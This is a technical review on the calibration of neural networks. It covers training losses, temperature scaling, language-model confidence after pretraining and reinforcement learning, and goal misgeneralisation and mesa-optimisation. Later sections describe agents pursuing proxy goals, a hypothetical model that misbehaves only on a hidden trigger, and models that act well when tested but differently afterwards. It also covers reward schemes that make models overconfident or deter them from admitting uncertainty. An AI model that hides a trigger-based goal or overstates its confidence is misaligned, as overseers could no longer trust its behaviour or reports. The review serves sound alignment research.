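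They trained 101-layer ResNets this way. On CIFAR-100, the log loss on test images was 2.98 with ordinary training, 1.78 after temperature scaling and 1.58 with label smoothing. With the slower last layer, it was 1.08, and accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5%. The gain was smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the log loss fell from 0.64 to 0.38, the same as with temperature scaling, and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the method's log loss was 1.57, worse than the 1.19 with temperature scaling and the 1.03 with label smoothing.

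This experiment is evidence that the optimiser's settings matter, because the loss and the data stayed the same. It does not show that SGD normally penalises bad patterns too slowly. When a loss has no minimum, the final network depends on how far each layer has moved when training stops, and a slower last layer has probably grown less. The higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests that the earlier layers also learned better features.

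### Does the advantage survive temperature scaling?

An engineer with held-out data can always apply temperature scaling after training, so a change to the loss is worth making only if it still helps after that correction. Wang and colleagues found that such changes usually do not help after scaling. They trained 32-layer ResNets on images and a smaller network on news articles. The table compares their results with those published a year earlier by Mukhoti and colleagues, who used a 50-layer ResNet for the images. Each cell gives the ECE before and after scaling.

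| Study | Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | House numbers | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 News | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.038 → 0.038 |
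| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.044 → 0.014 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.016 → 0.010 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.175 → 0.034 | 0.078 → 0.040 | 0.045 → 0.020 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | 20 News | 0.179 → 0.024 | 0.048 → 0.025 | 0.069 → 0.022 |

In every row, cross-entropy has the highest ECE before scaling but does at least as well as label smoothing after scaling. The same holds for all eleven combinations of network and dataset that Mukhoti and colleagues tested. Many of the differences are too small to matter individually, but nearly all are in the same direction.

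Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the ECE *before* temperature scaling. This favoured cross-entropy, because it selected penalised networks that scaling could improve only a little. But they also varied the strength of label smoothing and found that stronger smoothing gave a worse ECE even at the best possible temperature, so the choice of strength does not explain away the result.

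They think this happens because the penalties erase information about which examples are hard. For each training image, they recorded the point in training after which the network always classified it correctly. With cross-entropy, images learned early ended with larger logits than images learned late, but with label smoothing the two groups had similar logits.

The earlier two-class network, which is always right on half of its inputs and right 80% of the time on the other half, shows why this matters. When every input had the same logit gap, the log loss after temperature scaling was 0.325. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 might give every input a gap of 2.9, which would lead to the same loss after scaling. If cross-entropy without smoothing instead gives gaps of 10 on the easy inputs and 3 on the hard ones, the network is badly overconfident on the hard ones. But a temperature of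 about 2 turns those gaps into confidences of 0.99 and 0.82, which are nearly right, and the log loss is then 0.254.

Label smoothing damages refinement, which ECE does not measure. Singh and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration and refinement for most of the methods they tested.

Tests of whether confidence can identify a network's mistakes give similar results. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting mistakes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extended the finding to other ways of estimating confidence. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested a network trained on images of house numbers, which was usually more confident on those images than on images from other datasets. When they compared one random image of each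 kind, the network was more confident on the house number 95% of the time with ordinary training and 81% with label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, however, label smoothing slightly increased the equivalent percentage.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse of focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. As expected, it usually made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave better calibration than cross-entropy, with a lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets.

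The objection is weaker against focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues' version had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after scaling in all eleven combinations they tested, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Wang and colleagues used different networks and a different schedule for *γ*. In their experiments, focal loss lowered accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the news articles, which suggests that their settings were too strong for the networks to learn well. Mukhoti and colleagues' networks lost little or no accuracy.

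The objection also depends on new inputs resembling the calibration set. Label smoothing has an advantage when they don't, a case Wang and colleagues left to later work. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested networks on rotated house numbers and on distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Label smoothing gave a lower log loss than temperature scaling on all three, for example 2.54 against 3.32 on distorted CIFAR-100. Label smoothing's bias towards underconfidence probably helped, because distortion makes networks more overconfident.

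Horowitz and Gal (2026) designed the method in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* with the objection in mind. It keeps cross-entropy because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, and compares each training example with its ten nearest neighbours, adding a penalty when the network represents examples similarly but gives them different probabilities. They applied the same five post-hoc corrections to every training method in their comparison, including label smoothing and focal loss. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest log loss in seven of eight settings with image or tabular data. On text, its gains over cross-entropy were smaller, and other methods did better.

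Their analysis explains why the penalty and the temperature complement each other. If a network gives two similar inputs confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 when both should have 0.80, averaging gives 0.85 for both, and the total squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.005. Both confidences are still 0.05 too high, which further averaging cannot correct but a higher temperature can.

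## Language models: calibration after pretraining and after fine-tuning

Image classifiers usually go through the same training images many times, while large language models go through a huge collection of text in pretraining with little repetition. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The loss is again cross-entropy, with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

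A language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once, so each batch is new. The average loss on a batch, measured just before the update, therefore estimates the population loss. Image networks that were likewise trained on fresh data stayed nearly calibrated.

Calibration can worsen slightly during a small training run. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 for 3,000 steps on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Midway through training, confidence rose and expected calibration error (ECE) increased from 0.0049 to 0.0058, and from 0.033 to 0.040 on news articles. This happened in all five runs, but the increases are tiny. The paper does not report how often the model saw each article, so repetition may not be the cause.

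### Tokens, meanings and stated confidence

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital of France is Paris" 20%, and a sentence about Rome 10%. No wording has a probability above 40%, but the meaning "Paris" has a probability of 90%. If someone asks the model how sure it is, it may write "99%".

Calibration can be measured for three quantities in a language model: the probability of the next piece of text (next-token calibration), the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning (semantic calibration), and the confidence that the model states in words (verbal calibration). A model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the text, so they have to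 rely on stated confidence and on signals such as hedging or refusing to answer.

Next-token calibration is enough for multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one token (A, B, C or D). In the best-known measurement, a pair of histograms that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, the pretrained model was well calibrated on such questions but no longer was after reinforcement learning.

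### The rescaling argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint those histograms and give a short argument for why pretraining produces calibration. Take all texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. Let *b* be the total probability that the model gives this group and *a* the share of real text that belongs to it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the group by *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The expected loss changes by

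ln(1 − *b* + *bs*) − *a* ln *s*.

At *s* = 1 the slope of this expression is *b* − *a*. A slightly smaller *s* therefore lowers the loss if the model gives the group too much probability (*b* > *a*), and a slightly larger *s* lowers it if the model gives too little (*b* < *a*). With *b* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7, the loss is lowest at *s* = 0.58, where it is 0.028 less than at *s* = 1. If no such rescaling can reduce a model's loss, then *a* = *b*.

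This is a simple case of the theorem on post-processing, and it similarly assumes that the model can represent the rescaled version of itself. It also applies to the probabilities at only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

Kalai and colleagues use the argument to explain why pretrained models state falsehoods. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates. It still has to give one date when it answers, and the answer looks as definite as a correct one. They prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

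When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. These errors are compatible with calibrated probabilities, because each wrong date had a low probability. Only the wording is overconfident, and repeated sampling can expose the uncertainty.

### Calibration of meanings

To measure a model's confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the answers by meaning, using text matching for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

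Nothing in pretraining refers to meanings, so it is surprising that language models are ever calibrated about the meanings of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation but fully prove only one of the steps.

The proved result is that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when one kind of adjustment cannot lower its loss. This adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in the most likely group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence in that group, called its semantic confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of every wording in that group by 0.64 and rescaling brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

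The next step in the argument is to assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements of this kind. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about the best network of each size partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved the assumption for models trained by gradient descent.

The argument also depends on which adjustments are easy for a language model to make. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting its answer at the first token, before the answer is complete. Let *g* be the probability that the final answer will belong to the most likely group if the model writes a particular token next. To multiply the group's probability by 0.64, the model must multiply the probability of that token by 1 − 0.36*g* and then rescale. A token that makes "Paris" certain gets a factor of 0.64, while an opening such as "The", after which "Paris" still has a probability of 0.7,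 gets about 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if these values of *g* are available, but they do not prove that training finds the circuit.

The explanation leads to the testable prediction that a pretrained model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

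### Results for pretrained and fine-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Their datasets included two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. These models learned by gradient descent on cross-entropy, as the overconfident image classifiers did, so this training method does not always produce overconfidence.

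With chain of thought on mathematics, pretrained models became underconfident, because the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a weak lead. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the rest give various wrong answers, confidence in the most common answer is 0.6 even though it is right. A single attempt would be right 60% of the time, so only the confidence in the most common answer is too low. This result fits the prediction, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before starting it.

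The researchers also tested the prediction directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to output the distribution of each model's final answers without any reasoning. Where the add-on succeeded, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated. This test used only grade-school mathematics problems.

Models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The most informative comparison involved three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

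- the pretrained model;
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to example responses;
- a version after both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other.

Only the DPO version was severely miscalibrated. The DPO loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A larger relative increase always lowers the loss on that pair, so nothing in the loss makes the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

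### A reward that favours certainty

Reinforcement learning also replaces the proper loss. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. In mathematics and programming the score is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, three answers to a question are right with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives each answer with the matching probability is calibrated, and its average reward is

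0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

The best policy is to give the first answer every time, which earns 0.6 on average. A model that does this has a semantic confidence of 1 but is right 60% of the time.

Cross-entropy would favour the matching model. Its expected loss is 0.90, compared with 1.85 for a model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each.

In this example, the optimisation has worked correctly. The developers changed the objective, and the behaviour follows the new one. Even unlimited new questions would not help, because always giving the first answer would still score highest.

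Grading answers only as right or wrong also discourages a model from saying "I don't know", which earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right then earns 0.5 on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 3, so the model should abstain in the second case. This rewards a sensible decision about when to answer, but it doesn't require an exact probability.

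In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a theorem that rewarding correctness leads a model to put all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that one of the best policies has this form. If several responses are correct, spreading probability among them earns the same reward. Unlike in the example with three answers, each response to a given question in their setting is definitely right or wrong, so certainty about the right response is justified on the training questions. They argue that this certainty carries over to similar questions where the same response is wrong, which is closer to what happens in overconfident image classifiers.

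### How much worse does reinforcement learning make calibration?

Measurements from 2026 are less clear-cut than the theory. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

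To show that overconfidence had nevertheless worsened, they used a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. After GRPO, this number is larger than the ordinary ECE, which is impossible by their definition. The two figures must come from different calculations, so the reported increase is weak evidence.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three training methods on the same data, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. For classification tasks, they computed the model's confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over seven tasks. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a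 randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 81% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 88% |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 81% |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 79% |

ECE also fell slightly here under GRPO and DPO. The starting models in both studies had already undergone reinforcement learning, so neither study shows what happens to a calibrated pretrained model. The GPT-4 histograms and the Mistral comparison are better evidence on that. The table does show that returning to cross-entropy restored most of the lost calibration, at least on the kinds of task the training data covered.

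The repair made the models' confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the models do this only when their confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, confidences clustered near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

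### Overfitting is a separate problem

Supervised fine-tuning can still cause overconfidence through memorisation, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and developers may train on them several times. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* found a late decline in calibration, which fits this pattern.

More data or earlier stopping should reduce overconfidence caused by memorisation, and log loss on held-out examples will rise as the problem develops. These remedies do not work for overconfidence caused by rewarding correct answers, because a model can become certain while its average reward on held-out questions keeps improving, and developers who monitor only that reward will not detect the problem.

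In Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning, the choice of examples also affected accuracy. Training on the original solutions to a set of grade-school mathematics problems lowered accuracy on such problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions that the model itself had written raised it to 94.6%.

### Putting a proper loss into the reward

A direct remedy is to have the model state its confidence and score it with a proper loss. RLCR, a method from 2025, adds a Brier score term to the reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence.

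If an answer is right with probability *a*, the best confidence to state is *a*, which gives an expected reward of *a*². For the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The model therefore still does best by always giving the first answer, but now with a stated confidence of 0.6. This stated confidence is calibrated, but the model's semantic confidence, measured by repeated sampling, is still 1.

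In principle, then, one reward can favour both accuracy and calibrated confidence, but Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere during training. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the gradient for accuracy points partly against the gradient for calibration. Making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high.

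The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates the calibration gradient. Suppose a model gives a correct response with a confidence of 0.9 half the time and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.7 the other half. Its average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.50. If the share of correct responses rises to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.82, further from the old target of 0.50, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. The conflict is narrower than the theorem suggests, though it may still slow training.

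Their own method, DCPO, separates the two goals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. The second reward depends on the distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the share of correct responses in the group with the score of the individual response. If five of eight responses are correct, that share is 0.625.

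The reward uses the absolute distance between the confidence and the target, which is not a proper loss when the target is a single outcome of 0 or 1. Using the group's share of correct responses as the target avoids this problem, because that share already estimates a probability. The proof that the method gives the right confidence assumes a proper loss, so it does not cover this reward.

The table shows averages over the same five sets of mathematics problems, with ECE calculated from stated confidence.

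| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness reward only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, Brier score in the reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Adding the Brier score removed more than half of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. That set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. GRPO without a request for stated confidence averaged 60.4%, so DCPO is about as accurate as ordinary training. On programming tasks, DCPO lowered the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175, also with no loss of accuracy.

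A low ECE on familiar tasks may not carry over to others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked only how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one answer. Such predictions can identify questions where the probabilities are spread over several answers, but not errors that the model makes consistently. If reinforcement learning has made a model nearly certain of every answer, there would be few such questions to identify.

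### Stated confidence in recent models

The developers of the leading models publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers usually cannot see these models' token probabilities, so they test stated confidence. Scale AI, for example, calculates a calibration error from stated confidence for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, though its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

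*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that the models could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always giving 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, whose stated confidence was either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly every question.

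Some of the best models were underconfident instead, including Claude Opus 4.6 in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

Brier scores depend on refinement as well as calibration, so they need to be read alongside accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored 0.143, so its actual score shows that its confidence was informative. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's.

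Calibration was much worse in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate each chance. The model then worked on them until September 1. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9.

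| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513, far above that of the worst image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested. The model chose the conjectures by its own estimates. This selection does not explain the error, because a calibrated forecaster's estimates of 0.6 are right 60% of the time whatever the cut-off, but it does mean that the study has no information about problems to which the model would have given less than 50%. Several of the solved conjectures were closely related, so the nine successes count as fewer than nine independent results.

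The estimates still helped to rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had given estimates of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that high estimates often reflected real mathematical structure that the model could use, but that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first reduction as a complete proof. The study measured only the finished model, so it cannot show whether pretraining, reinforcement learning or the novelty of the task caused the error.

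## What overconfidence shows about other gaps between objective and behaviour

A model can become overconfident because it memorised its training labels or because it was rewarded for correct answers, and these causes need different remedies. It is also hard to choose a remedy when other systems behave in ways their designers did not want, because the behaviour alone seldom shows where training went wrong.

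### Four places where a gap can open

Each of the four sources of error in this table has produced miscalibration as well as failures that have little to do with confidence.

| Where the gap opens | Calibration case | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| The loss misses the aim | A reward for correct answers alone makes a language model too certain | A classifier trained without regard to costs overlooks likely cases of pneumonia |
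| The training data misrepresent the population | A network memorises a few thousand images and is too sure about new ones | An agent that practised only the start of a game keeps collecting shields after the danger has passed |
| The optimiser stops short or favours some solutions | Gradient descent relies on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions | Agents trained to reach one object choose consistently between objects they never had to choose between |
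| Use differs from training | A temperature fitted to clear photographs is wrong for distorted ones | An agent trained with a coin at the end of every level runs past coins placed elsewhere |

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If an X-ray has a 5% chance of showing pneumonia, a classifier should report it, because the expected harm of not reporting it (0.05 × 99 = 4.95) exceeds that of reporting it (0.95). A classifier trained on ordinary cross-entropy will usually pick "healthy", the more probable answer. Its probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but its training loss did not account for how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

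In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a small grid world, rewarding them for collecting apples and penalising them for colliding with monsters. Shields earned no reward, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster it ran into. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so it learned to concentrate on shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not do this.

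The reward was correct throughout. Even the short episodes contained some evidence against a constant preference for shields, since only apples earned a reward. But that preference reduced the reward only slightly in the first 25 steps.

The influence of the training algorithm is easiest to see where the objective leaves a choice open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were largely predictable, even though training had not constrained them. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

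Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Agents that later trained on a second object remained biased toward features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the second, an effect that Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation.

Such preferences depend on the whole set-up, including the network's architecture. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a similar maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape here.

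### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

After training, the agent was good at reaching the end of such levels. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

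The number of coins collected understates the failure, because many coins lie on the agent's path to the right. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. *CoinRun* notes that this small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Agents needed more varied training in a maze game where they had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

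Another test examined what the CoinRun agent had learned instead of going to the coin. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, so no single mistaken goal describes the whole agent.

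### Learned search

A goal stored inside the agent might seem to explain its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this idea precise. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser.

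Such a network has a mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective that gradient descent optimises. The inner alignment problem is making these two objectives agree, and the outer alignment problem is making the base objective agree with the designers' intentions. Inner alignment could fail if, for example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things will do perfectly in training, but in a building with blue doors and red furniture, it will use the same navigation skills to reach the furniture.

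The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so a system is not an optimiser just because its behaviour serves a purpose. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers, in general, do not perform optimisation either. Such a classifier has no mesa-objective, so its overconfidence is not an inner alignment failure in their sense.

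Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, has argued that harmful generalisation does not require internal search either. He imagines a lunar lander trained only on red landing pads. It might learn a few fixed rules, such as firing one thruster harder when the red ground is to the left. The lander would not compare plans, but it would steer skilfully into a red crater and miss a blue landing pad. Barnett adds that a system built from many such rules could be very capable, particularly if some of them called on powerful subroutines.

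Evan Hubinger replied that a system that switches between objectives according to its situation still fits the mesa-optimisation framework. He also thought that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimisation, though he was unsure. Overconfident classifiers support Barnett's more modest claim, since they have a systematic fault and perform no search. But Barnett and Hubinger disagree about whether a system without search could be capable enough to be dangerous, and this evidence cannot resolve that.

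Later researchers mostly avoided the question by defining goal misgeneralisation through behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that it can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their experiments do not demonstrate any. Shah, Varma and colleagues say it occurs when a model's behaviour in a new situation fits some other goal, although a little tuning would make it do the intended task there. The model need not represent that other goal internally.

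An overconfident classifier comes close to meeting this definition. Tuning one number, the temperature, is often enough to roughly calibrate its probabilities. Its untuned behaviour fits the goal "give the most likely class a probability of 1", though few people would call that a goal. A behavioural definition is useful for finding failures, but a system can meet it without planning anything.

### Is inner misalignment more than a failure to generalise?

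If goals can be a matter of behaviour alone, inner misalignment may be just another name for poor generalisation. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* similarly claims that if the training algorithm optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure, whether or not the network contains an optimiser. On this view, the training levels in CoinRun are part of the specification, and they specify the wrong task. A related argument is that if a network does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, the only remaining risk is a change in the inputs, whether or not the network contains a planner.

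Hubinger accepts that inner alignment is part of robustness, the wider problem of getting systems to work in new conditions. But he thinks it needs separate attention, because a network with its own objective could behave perfectly on every training example that anyone can generate. His example is a model that starts to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a certain 617-digit number. Nobody knew how to factor that number, so designers could not produce training data that would reveal the problem.

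Shah, Varma and colleagues also treat goal misgeneralisation as a subset of generalisation failures, but they single it out because an agent that remains competent can do much more damage than one that breaks down. They tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck and achieved nothing when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them.

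Part of the disagreement is about what "objective" means. Hubinger judges a base objective by the policy that would be best with perfect training and unlimited data, including data from situations that never occurred in training. By that standard the CoinRun reward is fine, because the best policy over all levels collects the coin wherever it is. If the objective means the reward on the actual training levels, running to the right is just as good as collecting the coin, so both descriptions of the agent are correct.

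Even specialists apply the terms inconsistently. In *Pop quiz*, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified two descriptions of a failure, the second of which only added information to the first. Most called the first an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure. *Pop quiz* concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking instead whether a failure was caused mainly by incorrect training rewards or by inductive biases, the factors that determine how a system generalises from its training. This question is clearer, but it fits overconfidence badly. A network that memorises its training labels has a proper loss and may have correct labels, which leaves inductive biases as the cause. Yet any algorithm that fully minimised the same training loss would make the network at least as confident. The problem is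 the small number of training examples, which is neither an incorrect reward nor an inductive bias.

The loss, the data and generalisation are enough to explain overconfidence. The additional idea of a learned objective becomes useful when a system might behave well because it is being tested, then behave differently afterwards.

### What the classifier and the coin-runner have in common

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a condition that applies to both cases. It compares a true goal, such as finding cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. A training situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such situations never provide a training signal against the proxy, however often the agent trains on them.

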